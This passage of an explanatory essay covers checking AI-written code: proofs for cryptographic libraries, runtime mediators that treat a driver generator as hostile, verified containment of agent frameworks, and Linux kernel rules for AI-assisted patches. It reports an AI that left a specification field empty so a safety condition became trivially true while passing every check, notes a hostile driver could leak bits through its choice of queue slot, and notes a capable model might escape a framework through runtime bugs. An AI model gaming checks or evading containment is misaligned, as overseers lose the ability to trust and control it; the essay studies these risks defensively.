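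The largest source-code result of this kind is for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, proved that 16,700 lines of its Rust code never panic and compute what the standards require. They used Aeneas, the same Rust-to-Lean translator that developers use alongside Google's Anneal. The Lean development has 237,000 lines, about 14 for each line of Rust, compared with 23 lines of proof per line of C for seL4. AI agents wrote proofs on their own and helped formalize the cryptographic standards and the special processor instructions that the code uses, but Ho and colleagues found that the formalization still requires expert design and review. A proof about source code therefore still needs a small model of the processor where the program uses special processor instructions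 directly.

### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

In February 2026, two cryptography firms had a dispute over what it means to call a whole library "verified." On February 5, Symbolic Software published five new vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, which produces verified cryptographic code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which uses "CE Labs" for Cryspen, names the affected libraries as libcrux, hpke-rs and libcrux-psq. It also alleges that Cryspen blocked Symbolic Software's GitHub account, closed its pull requests even though they contained working fixes, and accused it of bad faith.

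Cryspen answered a week later with a post on the strengths and limits of formal verification. Symbolic Software quotes the post's central claim: "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". Cryspen added that it would be very interested to know whether its code-generation tools had introduced a bug.

Both firms could be right about the facts. If the bugs are in functions that have no proof, the proofs held and the libraries were still vulnerable, as happened with CompCert's front end and lean-zip's archive parser. The firms would then be disagreeing about the label "verified". Cryspen's distinction is legitimate, and proofs that nobody has broken are worth having. But customers install the whole library, so the distinction is useful to them only if they can easily tell which functions have proofs. A customer who reads "verified" on a package without knowing which functions that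 covers misunderstands the risk, whoever is to blame.

Cryspen's remark about code generation suggests another weak spot, the translation from Rust into languages in which people can write proofs. Cryspen's tool hax does this translation, and if it translated a function wrongly, the proof would be about a different program from the one that runs. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026), which reports on a project that used hax to verify Rust code, cites a critique of "structural gaps" in Cryspen's pipeline. Aeneas does the same job for SymCrypt's proofs, so it is part of their trusted base. DeepMind's method avoids the problem because its only translation step is reading the bytes of the binary as instructions.

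### False confidence from AI-written specifications

Proofs can mislead even when they cover every line of the code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software written in SPARK, a version of the Ada language with a built-in prover. Unlike with libsignal, AI agents wrote the program itself. They also wrote many of the contracts, and two of the resulting bugs passed every proof.

One error was in FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, which comes in three sizes. The agent's encoder packed two bits into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest size, but the other two need three and four. The contract contained the same mistake, so the prover accepted the code. Known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with published correct values, revealed the error.

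The other bug was in SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote machines. Both sides derive their encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, including a shared secret $K$, a hash $H$ of the handshake, and a letter $X$ that distinguishes one key from another:

$$\text{correct: }\mathrm{HASH}(K\,\|\,H\,\|\,X\,\|\,\textit{id})\qquad\text{agent's: }\mathrm{HASH}(K\,\|\,X\,\|\,H\,\|\,\textit{id})$$

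The proofs again succeeded. The handshake with OpenSSH, the standard implementation, also succeeded, because neither side uses the new keys until the handshake is over, but the first encrypted packet failed. If the developers had tested only two copies of the agent's program against each other, they would have seen nothing wrong, since both would have derived the same wrong keys.

*The Prover Is the Judge* concludes that no single check suffices. It ranks proof as the strongest, followed by known-answer tests, tests against other people's implementations, and measurements of whether the running time depends on secret data. The timing measurements are needed because an attacker can sometimes work out a key from small timing differences, which a proof of correct output doesn't address. Succinct warns that people have to check by hand whether a formal statement means what its author intended.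 An agent working on FrodoKEM made the same mistake in both the code and the contract, a risk that was only hypothetical for lean-zip.

DeepMind guarded against this by having experts review every specification of Signal, and the agents did not write the code. But the theorems about Signal are harder to test than an SSH client. An SSH client that derives the wrong keys can't connect to OpenSSH, but a messenger can leak its keys and still deliver every message, so testing it against other programs doesn't check secrecy. Restoring old bugs is about the closest substitute, and it covers only the kinds of mistake already found.

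## Checking effects as the code runs: AI-written device drivers

Each new release of libsignal has to be proved again. This requirement is a bigger problem for device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls disks, network cards and other hardware, because they exist in thousands of versions and keep changing. A driver's mistakes can also be permanent, since a disk can't recover data it has overwritten. Some researchers therefore argue that when an AI writes a driver, the computer should check what the driver does as it runs.

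AI-written drivers already exist. According to Phoronix's *Claude Code / AI Shows Potential For Reverse-Engineering Hardware For Linux Support*, Christian Schaller of Red Hat used Claude Code to write a basic Linux driver for an unsupported film scanner. Claude Code recorded the scanner's USB traffic with the Windows driver to work out how to control it. Varankin (2026), in *Rebuilding brcmfmac Wi-Fi driver with the help of AI*, reports on a similar project for FreeBSD, but doubts that AI can yet write something reliable in one go.

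Compiling is a weak test of AI-written drivers. *Keeping Up with the Kernel* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on adapting Linux drivers to changes in the rest of the kernel. DeepSeek Flash made the same change as the kernel's developers in 41.0% of tasks where the old driver no longer compiled, but in 3.3% of tasks where it still compiled and the developers had moved to a newer interface. These figures understate the model's ability, because some of its other patches were acceptable alternatives. Others compiled but were defective or incomplete.

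### Why a proof may not be enough

*Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler, 2026) considers a company that has a model write a driver for its own hardware and workload. Whenever the specification changes or someone finds a bug, the company generates a new driver instead of patching the old one. Hu and colleagues assume the generator may be hostile, so they trust nothing the driver reports.

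They argue that a proof protects the company only if four conditions hold:

- the generator supplies a checkable proof for every new version
- the model of the machine that the proof relies on is complete and correct
- every tool between the proof and the binary works properly
- the binary that runs is the one the proof is about

They write that if any condition fails, the proof fails silently and the driver acts anyway, but this is too strong for the first condition. With proof-carrying code, the host refuses a driver that arrives without a valid proof, so the company lacks a driver but loses no data. The fourth condition is fairly easy to meet, because the host can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the binary with the one on record.

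The machine model and the tools are the main weaknesses, because an error there gives no warning. Symbolic Software describes a silent failure in libcrux, one of the libraries in its dispute with Cryspen. In November 2025, a version of the library's digital-signature code turned out to give different outputs on different machines. A silent failure in a driver can be harder to undo, because a user can recompute a wrong signature but not data that the driver has overwritten.

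### A write to the wrong block

Hu and colleagues would give the driver no direct power over the device. The driver only proposes commands, and a fixed, handwritten program called the mediator performs them. A disk write would go as follows:

1. The kernel asks the mediator to write eight blocks, numbers 100 to 107, from a memory buffer $B$. The mediator passes the request to the driver.
2. The driver asks which slots in the device's command queue are free and which buffers the device may use. The mediator answers and attaches a token that the driver can't forge. The token is good only for this request and this answer, and it expires.
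3. The driver proposes a command and returns the token.
4. The mediator checks that the token is current and unused. It then compares the command with its own copy of the kernel's request.
5. If the command passes, the mediator sends it to the device, reads the actual result and reports it to the kernel. If not, the device receives nothing.

With $r$ for the kernel's request and $p$ for the driver's proposal, the specification of a write is

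$$p.\mathrm{op}=\mathrm{WRITE}\ \wedge\ p.\mathrm{block}=r.\mathrm{block}\ \wedge\ p.\mathrm{len}=r.\mathrm{len}\ \wedge\ p.\mathrm{buf}=r.\mathrm{buf}\ \wedge\ p.\mathrm{slot}\in\mathrm{Free}$$

The driver chooses only the queue slot, and the request fixes everything else.

Suppose the driver proposes to write the eight blocks starting at block 200. The mediator rejects the command because $200\neq 100$. A check needs the original request to catch this mistake. An IOMMU, hardware in many computers that limits which memory a device can use, would allow the write because it doesn't receive block numbers and $B$ is a permitted buffer. A monitor that checks only whether commands are safe for the device would also accept it, because 200 is a valid block number. Tests before deployment would miss the mistake if none of them used the block number that triggers it.

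The mediator also accepts each token only once, so the driver can't turn one request into two writes.

### Permission and correctness

Hu and colleagues classify checks by when they happen, at admission or at commit (just before each effect), and by whether they test that an effect is permitted or that it is the correct one. The table shows their scheme, with methods from earlier sections added.

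| | Permission: may the code do this? | Correctness: does the specification call for this? |
|---|---|---|
| At admission, once per version | Lists of allowed operations; the eBPF verifier; Rust's borrowing rules; TACIT's types | The proofs about lean-zip and libsignal; test suites |
| At commit, for every effect | Agents' sandboxes; TACIT's check of file paths; safety monitors for drivers | The mediator |

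Necula and Lee proved that their packet filters followed a safety policy, but a filter could follow that policy and still let through the wrong packets. Their proofs therefore fit better under permission than in the cell for correctness at admission, where Hu and colleagues put proof-carrying code. The same technique could also carry a proof of correctness.

Checking effects as the code runs matters most when the code changes often. A new driver needs new tests or a new proof, but the mediator stays the same, and the new driver gains no extra power.

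### Six conditions

A mediator works only if the effects it observes contain enough information. Hu and colleagues give six conditions and explain them by comparing a driver with a file system, the part of an operating system that organizes a disk into files and directories. Suppose an AI has written the file system, and a mediator monitors the disk blocks that the file system writes.

- *Legibility* means that each effect shows which operation it belongs to. A device command to write a block is labelled as a write. When a file system changes a directory's block and the map of used blocks, it could be creating a directory, deleting one, renaming one or corrupting the disk.
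- *Spec-input observability* means that the mediator can see everything the specification refers to. Whether a user may create a directory depends on the user's credentials, and the operating system no longer passes these along at the level of blocks.
- *Correlatability* means that the mediator can group effects into operations and put the operations in order. Each of the driver's proposals is one operation. A file system's block writes for several operations arrive mixed together without labels.
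- *Completeness* means that every change visible from outside goes through the mediator. A driver that shares writable memory with the kernel could change it without proposing anything.
- *Outcome enumerability* means that the specification lists every result an operation can have. For a disk write, these are success, a device error and a partial write.
- *Explicit durability* means that the driver has to propose a separate operation to make data survive a crash. A successful write shows only that the bytes reached the device.

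Block writes do not meet the conditions of legibility, spec-input observability and correlatability. To compensate, the mediator would have to reconstruct what each group of writes was for, and would end up reimplementing much of the file system. Careful engineering can usually meet the other three conditions.

Whether the mediator can check a block write therefore depends on the specification. If the specification is about blocks, the mediator can compare the write with the request, but a block write doesn't contain enough information to check a specification about directories. An older tool, Recon, does check file systems at the block level, but according to Hu and colleagues it catches only structural damage, so it would accept a well-formed change that nobody had requested.

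Hu and colleagues conclude that the mediator should work at the interface the specification describes. For a file system, this is the layer where programs ask to create a directory or write a file. The mediator has to keep its own record of every file name and a fingerprint of each file, far more than a driver's list of queue slots.

### What monitored drivers cost

*Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* is a position paper. Hu and colleagues have not implemented the design, formally proved anything about it or measured it.

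*Device Driver Safety Through a Reference Validation Mechanism* (Williams, Reynolds and colleagues, 2008) describes the closest system that anyone has built. It ran Linux drivers as ordinary processes outside the kernel of Nexus, a research operating system. A monitor checked every command against a description of safe behaviour for that device. If a driver broke the rules, the system stopped it and reset the device. Williams and colleagues estimated that writing such a description takes one to five days.

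The monitored network driver moved data about as fast as a driver in the kernel, but was somewhat slower at sending small packets. Streaming video used about 2.5 times as much processor time. One check for USB devices took at least 190 microseconds and ran every millisecond, which would probably be too slow for high-speed USB. These figures come from a Pentium 4 computer, so they are only a rough guide to the overhead today.

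The monitor stopped every malicious driver the researchers wrote. They also changed some of the network driver's operations at random, to imitate attacks they hadn't thought of. Without the safety rules, the 31st run damaged the network card so badly that no driver could start it again. With the rules, the driver went through 1,200 runs.

Williams and colleagues' monitor would still accept the write to block 200. Williams and colleagues did not expect such monitors to enforce everything applications want from a driver, and recommended checking the rest at a higher level. A file system that stores checksums could detect the error when it next read block 100 and found the old data. But without a backup, it couldn't restore what had been in block 200, so Hu and colleagues have a good reason to check before the write.

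### What the mediator takes for granted

The mediator enforces its specification, including any mistakes in it. If the condition on length were missing from the formula above, the driver could write 800 blocks instead of eight. The mediator's own code also has to be correct, and Hu and colleagues don't claim that their trusted base is smaller than that of a proof.

Each device also needs an adapter, which is trusted code that turns an approved command into the exact signals the hardware expects. Hu and colleagues leave open whether people should verify adapters, audit them or find a way to avoid having to trust them. Devices differ most in these details, so if people have to write and check an adapter for every device, they will do much of the work the AI was supposed to do.

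The mediator also can't make a driver do its job. A hostile driver could propose nothing, or always pick the worst slot it is allowed to use. Hu and colleagues suggest deadlines, resource limits and a fallback, such as a simple, trusted driver.

Finally, the mediator works only if the driver has no other connection to the outside, including to the kernel, the device's registers and the memory that the device reads. This isolation is itself a sandbox, separate from the container where the agent wrote the driver. The guarantee therefore depends on how the production machine is set up, not on the agent's environment. If an administrator loads the same driver into an ordinary Linux kernel, the protection is gone. Isolation can also have flaws. *SoK* (2024), a survey of driver isolation, examines vulnerabilities at the interfaces between the isolated parts.

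### Proofs that reach the binary

Hu and colleagues write that compilers are rarely verified. Most software is still built with unverified compilers, but this is a weaker objection than it used to be. DeepMind's proofs about libsignal concern the compiled binary, so they don't depend on a compiler being correct. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) provides a similar example for drivers. Pancake is a programming language designed for verification, and its compiler comes with a proof that the binary behaves as the source code specifies. The paper's verified driver performed very close to one written in C.

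Hu and colleagues accept that a system verified down to a trusted machine model needs no mediator. AI has made proofs much cheaper, so a company might be able to afford a new one for each driver. However, a driver's proof also needs a model of the device, and hardware makers don't always document their devices fully. The mediator needs much less information, namely which commands a request allows and which results the device can report.

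A proof down to the binary seems better for a driver that changes rarely, because the driver can then run at full speed. The mediator is more attractive for drivers that a company regenerates often, if its overhead turns out to be acceptable. The two approaches also combine well, because the mediator doesn't change with the driver, so one proof about the mediator would cover every driver it controls.

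### What no monitor can enforce

Some requirements cannot be enforced by any check that only watches a program run. Schneider proved this in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) for monitors that observe a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule.

Such a monitor sees one run, and only the part that has already happened. It can't allow a violation in the hope that a later step will make up for it, because the program might stop before then. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. The monitor can therefore enforce only *safety properties*, where some finite beginning of the run already shows any violation. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of acceptable runs, $\sigma$ a run and $\sigma[..i]$ its first $i$ steps. Then $\Gamma$ is a safety property if

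$$\sigma\notin\Gamma\ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall\tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau\notin\Gamma$$

In words, if a run breaks the rule, then after some step $i$ no continuation $\tau$ can make the run satisfy it. "The driver never writes a block that the kernel didn't request" is a safety property, because nothing that happens after such a write can undo the violation.

"The driver eventually answers every request" is not a safety property, because a driver that hasn't answered for an hour might still do so. Adding a five-second deadline makes it a safety property, but Schneider's monitor still can't enforce it, because the monitor can't stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

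A mediator that can take actions itself can enforce a little more than Schneider's monitor. When the deadline passes, it can report an error to the kernel or hand the request to the fallback driver. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) reviews research on monitors that insert or suppress actions. Such monitors can enforce some properties beyond safety.

Such monitors cannot check secrecy because, as with TACIT's secret files, that requires comparing several runs. Suppose a program reads a password and then sends the number 7. It leaked nothing if it sends 7 whatever the password is, but it leaked information if it would have sent 8 for a different password, and this run alone does not show which is true.

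The mediator has this gap too. The driver may choose any free queue slot, so if eight are free, its choice can encode three bits ($2^3=8$). A hostile driver could use these bits to tell anyone who can observe the queue which blocks a user reads, and the mediator would accept every choice because each one is permitted.

According to Schneider, a monitor can protect a secret by enforcing a stricter rule, such as forbidding a program to send any message after it has read a file. This also stops harmless programs, such as one that reads its settings and then sends a greeting. TACIT's types check the code itself and so allow many of these harmless programs. Later researchers have built monitors that compare several runs, such as those in *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021). Such a monitor can find a leak once two runs reveal it, but it can't rule out leaks in runs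 that haven't happened.

### A verified layer around an agent

The mediator is for code that an agent hands over. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies a similar idea to an agent's own actions by verifying the agent framework, the ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool.

The proof treats the AI as a function that may return any action at all, so it assumes nothing about the model's training or goals. In simplified notation, $s_i$ is the framework's state, $a_i$ the action that the AI chooses and $e_i$ the effect that the framework lets through. For a policy $\Pi$, the theorem is

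$$\forall a_0,a_1,\dots\in\mathcal{A}\quad\forall i:\ \Pi(s_i,a_i,e_i,s_{i+1})$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the framework offers. The proof first shows that a simple abstract model of the framework always obeys the policy. It then shows that every step of the detailed model matches a step of the abstract one. Dafny checks both parts and translates the verified code into Python.

Moon and Varshney used the method on PocketFlow, a very small framework, with four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only under its workspace directory, call only listed tools, and take a limited number of steps. AI agents wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

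Moon and Varshney give the AI that writes the safety property no access to the framework's code, so that it can't just describe what the code already does. When they tried the process without this barrier, the AI in one case left an important field of the specification empty, which made the safety condition on that field trivially true. The result passed Dafny and all three of the project's own quality checks.

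Moon and Varshney list several exclusions:

- Every effect has to pass through the verified framework. The theorem doesn't cover direct Python calls, other access to files or the network, bugs in Python or the kernel, or hardware faults.
- The proof concerns a model of the framework. No proof connects this model to the running Python program with respect to concurrency, timing or hardware.
- The policy can refer only to actions and the framework's state, so it can't require the AI to be truthful.
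- The result covers a framework with four kinds of action, and larger ones need more proof work.

They recommend using a sandbox as well, and warn that if a framework offers a general action such as "run this shell command", the guarantee is only as strong as the limits on that action. Most coding agents rely on a shell, so the method currently suits agents with a few narrow tools much better.

Moon and Varshney argue that the guarantee doesn't weaken as models improve. This is true of the theorem, but a more capable model is more likely to find a way around the framework, for example through a bug in the Python runtime.

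In Hu and colleagues' scheme, the framework's check counts as permission at commit, even though Moon and Varshney proved the checker correct in advance. The check would stop an agent from reading a file outside its workspace, but not from reading the wrong file inside it. The disk mediator can catch a wrong block because the kernel's request includes the block number. An agent's user usually makes the request in English, so the framework has nothing as exact to compare the action with.

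## Auditability: the Linux kernel's rules for AI-assisted patches

When nobody has written down exactly what a program should do, people have to judge the code themselves, and they need to know where it came from and what its author checked. The Linux kernel's developers have spent more than a year arguing about how to record this for AI-written code. Contributors email proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who each look after part of the kernel. Accepted patches run on phones and servers around the world.

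### The current rules

*AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, makes the human submitter fully responsible for an AI-assisted patch. The submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure its licence is compatible with the kernel's, and sign off on the patch. AI agents must not add a `Signed-off-by` line or send anything themselves.

According to *Sign your work*, a copy of the kernel's text, the signature refers to the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the contributor wrote the patch or otherwise has the right to pass it on as open source. The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* traces the certificate to the early 2000s, when a company called SCO Group claimed in court that the kernel contained its code without permission. Maintainers wanted a documented chain of who had submitted what, so each maintainer who passes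 a patch on adds another signature. The certificate doesn't cover quality, so a contributor could truthfully sign a patch that causes crashes.

The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* covers disclosure separately. It applies when a tool created a meaningful part of a contribution, but not to spelling fixes or mechanical renaming. Contributors should disclose where the content came from, for example by naming the tools, marking the parts the tools affected and explaining how the result was tested. If most of the code came from a few prompts, they should include the prompts. They must also understand everything they submit and be able to defend it, or maintainers can reject it without a detailed review.

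The rules for bug fixes are stricter. An AI assistant that finds a nontrivial bug has to attempt a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug, then write a fix, build and verify it, and state what it could not test. Under the security rules described in Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026), people should also seriously question a report if its reproducer doesn't work.

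### The rise and fall of a tag

Until the autumn of 2026, contributors also had to label AI-assisted patches. The debate began with Sasha Levin, a kernel developer who presented work on using language models for kernel development at a conference in June 2025 (Corbet (2025), *Supporting kernel development with large language models*). Corbet (2025) later traced the debate to a kernel patch that Levin had generated with a model. In July, Gilbert, in *[RFC PATCH] docs*, proposed that contributors disclose automatically generated code. Levin drafted the policy in a December 2025 patch, *[PATCH v2] docs*.

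The Linux 7.0 kernel documentation required a line such as `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`, which names the agent, the model and any specialized analysis tools. Christian Brauner, a maintainer, objected that this gave AI companies free advertising and reviewers little useful information. His shorter form, `Assisted-by: LLM`, was in the documentation by August. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* asked other developers for their views on it and mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches.

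Layton, another kernel developer, wanted to drop the requirement. He argued that many contributors ignored it and that it wasn't clear why the information was being collected. Some maintainers did find it useful. One replied to Layton's patch that the information helped them decide how to review a patch and how urgently, but that any readable note would do. A participant in the thread on Brauner's proposal pointed out that nobody could enforce the tag, because a contributor can deny having used a model and there is no definite proof.

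According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), about 30 senior developers met in Prague on October 8, 2026 and agreed to drop the tag for AI use. They suggested describing AI use in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes counted in the Linux 7.3 cycle, about 10%, had the tag, while one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. The first figure counts patches and the second counts people, but the tag clearly missed most AI use, so reviewers could infer almost nothing from its absence. By early November, the published policy no longer mentioned the tag.

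Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sarcastically told the developer Laurent Pinchart to stop using compilers and write patches in assembler. His serious point was that contributors must understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. The comparison between AI models and compilers is only partly fair. Developers who use a compiler submit the source code, so anyone can compile it again, but those who use a model submit its output, and the instructions that produced it are often lost.

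LPAR's critical blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that when serious defects turn up, it will be hard to tell whether a model introduced them. That is a loss in principle, but with one patch in ten labelled, such an analysis would already have been unreliable. The post also argues that unlabelled AI code will make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States, where AI output has no copyright. This is overstated, because the kernel contains decades of human-written code whose authors keep their rights.

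### Following one patch

An auditor may want four different things:

- *Origin*: which model wrote the code, who directed it and what instructions it received.
- *Checks*: which tests, analyses and reviews the code went through, and with what results.
- *Repeatability*: whether someone else can run those checks again.
- *Readability*: whether a person can understand the code well enough to explain and change it.

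Suppose a developer, Jane Doe, asks an agent to look for bugs in a network driver. The agent finds that the driver copies incoming data into a 2,048-byte buffer without checking the length. It writes a program that sends too much data, crashes a kernel in a virtual machine, adds a length check, rebuilds the kernel and confirms that the crash is gone. Doe reads the change, signs it and sends it with this message:

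```
net: example: check frame length before copying

A frame longer than the receive buffer overwrites the
memory after it. Drop such frames instead.

Found with an AI assistant. Tested in a virtual machine,
not on real hardware.

Fixes: 1a2b3c4d5e6f ("net: example: add receive path")
Signed-off-by: Jane Doe <jane@example.org>
```

The kernel's rules give the auditor part of each thing:

| | Supplied | Missing |
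|---|---|---|
| Origin | The people responsible, and a note that a tool found the bug | The model and prompts, unless Doe adds them |
| Checks | Doe's account of the tests and their limits | Evidence that the tests took place |
| Repeatability | The exact source code and the commit that introduced the bug | Often a public reproducer |
| Readability | Doe's duty to understand the change, and a maintainer's review | Any measure of how well either understood it |

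The reproducer may be missing because the bug could be a security vulnerability, if a stranger could send the oversized data. Help Net Security reports that fixes for vulnerabilities found with AI go through the public process, but the reproducers go privately to the maintainers. The kernel's security team has noticed that several researchers often find the same bug with AI on the same day, so hiding the fix "would protect nobody". Withholding the reproducer gives users some time to update, but it also prevents outside auditors from rerunning the most informative check.

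If Doe puts her prompts in a cover letter, they do not automatically become part of the code's permanent history. Git, which stores the kernel's source code, keeps the message attached to each change, but the cover letter stays in the mailing list's archive, where an auditor has to look for it.

Konstantin Ryabitsev offered a more useful kind of label in the discussion that Corbet started. He had taught an agent to add the line `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]` to a change in b4, a program that kernel developers use to handle patches. A reviewer can see from this that a model helped with both the code and its tests, so the tests may contain the same misunderstanding as the code, much as the FrodoKEM contract did.

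The best argument for recording the exact model is that it may later turn out to have been poisoned by an attacker. Maintainers would then want a list of every patch written with it, and they couldn't have compiled a complete one from the old tag. A participant in another mailing-list thread noted that the agent software now matters as well as the model, because developers can use the same software with different models.

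### From source code to the program people run

The kernel's rules cover source code, but most people install a binary that someone else compiled. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that began at Google, covers the compilation step. It centres on *provenance*, a statement of the build service, source code and instructions used to produce a file. The statement identifies the file by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte.

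SLSA's build levels determine how hard this statement is to forge. At level 1, the provenance only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps. Otherwise, a hostile agent that wrote the build script could steal the key and sign a false statement.

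A user who trusts the build service can stop there. Reproducible builds remove the need for that trust. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source code $c$, instructions $i$ and build environment $E$ (the compiler and other tools) gets exactly the same file:

$$\mathrm{hash}(\mathrm{build}(c,i,E))=h$$

Here $h$ is the hash of the published file. If several unrelated people get $h$, an attacker would have had to compromise all of them to insert something during the build. Small differences between builds often change the hash. The kernel normally records the build time and the computer's name in the binary, and some configurations create a new random signing key for each build, so developers have to fix these values in advance.

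Neither method tests the code. The download handler from the first section could have level 3 provenance and rebuild identically on any machine, and it would still send visitors other people's invoices. In 2024, a maintainer of the compression library XZ Utils was found to have hidden a backdoor in its release files, and anyone who rebuilt the library from those files would have reproduced the backdoor. If everyone used the same backdoored compiler, they would also get matching builds that were all compromised.

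Build provenance also doesn't show whether a model wrote the source. SLSA's newer rules for source repositories can provide evidence that two people reviewed a change, but not that either of them understood it.

### Whether reviewers keep up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share later reverted did not rise. This is the best evidence that a company can produce code much faster without overwhelming its quality control.

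This is still limited evidence about review. If the number of changes doubles and the reverted share stays the same, someone has twice as many reverted changes to deal with. Developers also revert only changes whose problems they notice. They notice a crash quickly but may miss a path traversal flaw until an attacker finds it. One firm's experience may not apply to volunteer projects, where nobody can order reviewers to work faster.

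Surveys by vendors sound more alarming. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for its 2026 *State of Code* report. It found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, yet only 48% always checked it before committing. Cloudsmith, which sells storage for software packages, found in 2025 that about a third of developers who use AI did not review its code before every deployment. Both companies profit from worry about unreviewed code, and their figures are self-reported. A colleague may also review a change after a developer commits it unchecked, so these surveys don't contradict the findings of He and colleagues.

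The kernel shows the pressure on volunteers and maintainers more directly. Its guidelines describe reviewers' time as scarce. According to Linux Magazine's *Linux 7.4 is "Much Healthier" Thanks to AI*, the two-week window for adding new work to Linux 7.4 brought in 19,671 commits, roughly 5,000 more than average. Torvalds took this as a good sign because AI-driven work was now arriving during that window instead of as late fixes. In August, he had attributed an unusually large batch of late fixes to AI reviews of the kernel (TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026)).

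Some of the new submissions make maintainers' work easier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains the eBPF code, said he was seeing more AI-provided fixes than bug reports. A bug report with a tested fix takes much less work to handle than a report alone. Torvalds thought most other parts of the kernel had not reached that point.

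Maintainers are also using AI to review patches. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) describes a reviewing bot called Sashiko and a budget for Meta's models. Developers run several leading models on each patch to filter out invented problems. AI review probably catches many honest mistakes, but the agents Sun and colleagues tested sometimes missed bugs in their own code, and several models may miss the same bug. No published figure shows how many bad patches still get into the kernel.

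### The Cyber Resilience Act

Companies that sell software in the European Union will have to meet a legal minimum, whatever a project's own rules. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. It makes no exception for AI-written code, so a company can't excuse a vulnerability by saying an agent wrote it.

Manufacturers must assess security risks, design the product accordingly, and release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. They must also check third-party components with due care, list at least the product's direct dependencies in a machine-readable file, and keep technical documentation for the authorities.

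From September 11, 2026, the act requires manufacturers to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Its other main requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Fines for breaking the core rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Doe is an unpaid contributor to the kernel, so she would not become liable for her driver fix. A company that sells a router running Linux is responsible for the router, including the kernel. The company could use the kernel's public history, signed provenance and its own test results as evidence of due care. The act doesn't require anyone to read every line of code or record which model wrote it.

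### Must people be able to read the code?

The kernel's developers insist that a person understand every patch, whereas Kleppmann expects people to stop reading AI-written code once a proof checker has verified it.

A human reader can notice a requirement nobody wrote down, which no checker can do. A reviewer who sees the download handler insert a visitor's text into a file path may ask about `..` even if the specification covers only existing reports. People also have to repair software when it fails unexpectedly. Regehr could say that Codex's compiler fixes seemed to work, but not why, which would be a problem during an outage.

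But human readers miss things, even in short and familiar code. The Heartbleed bug in the encryption library OpenSSL was a missing length check, much like the one in Doe's driver. A developer reviewed and accepted the change that introduced it in 2011, and the bug remained for more than two years. Agents also now produce code faster than anyone can read it carefully.

A specification can stay short while the code and proofs grow. For Signal, people needed to read only about 26,000 lines. Anyone can rerun the proof checker without trusting that the reviewer was careful or that the agent was honest. For lean-zip's decompressor, reading the reference decoder and rechecking the proofs gives better assurance of correct output than reading the optimized code.

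This works much less well when the check is a set of tests. Rerunning the Linux boot test wouldn't reveal that the Claude compiler calls GCC, but reading its code would.

The answer depends mostly on how completely the specification covers what users need. For compression, it covers nearly all of those needs. Most of the kernel has no such specification, and the developers' rule about understanding patches is reasonable there even though nobody can fully enforce it.

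Even if agents could soon regenerate a faulty program from scratch instead of repairing it, as Hu and colleagues imagine for drivers, a person or a model would still have to read the old code. Old programs contain years of small decisions, such as how long to wait for a slow disk, that exist only in the code. The company can carry these decisions over only by finding them and adding them to the specification.
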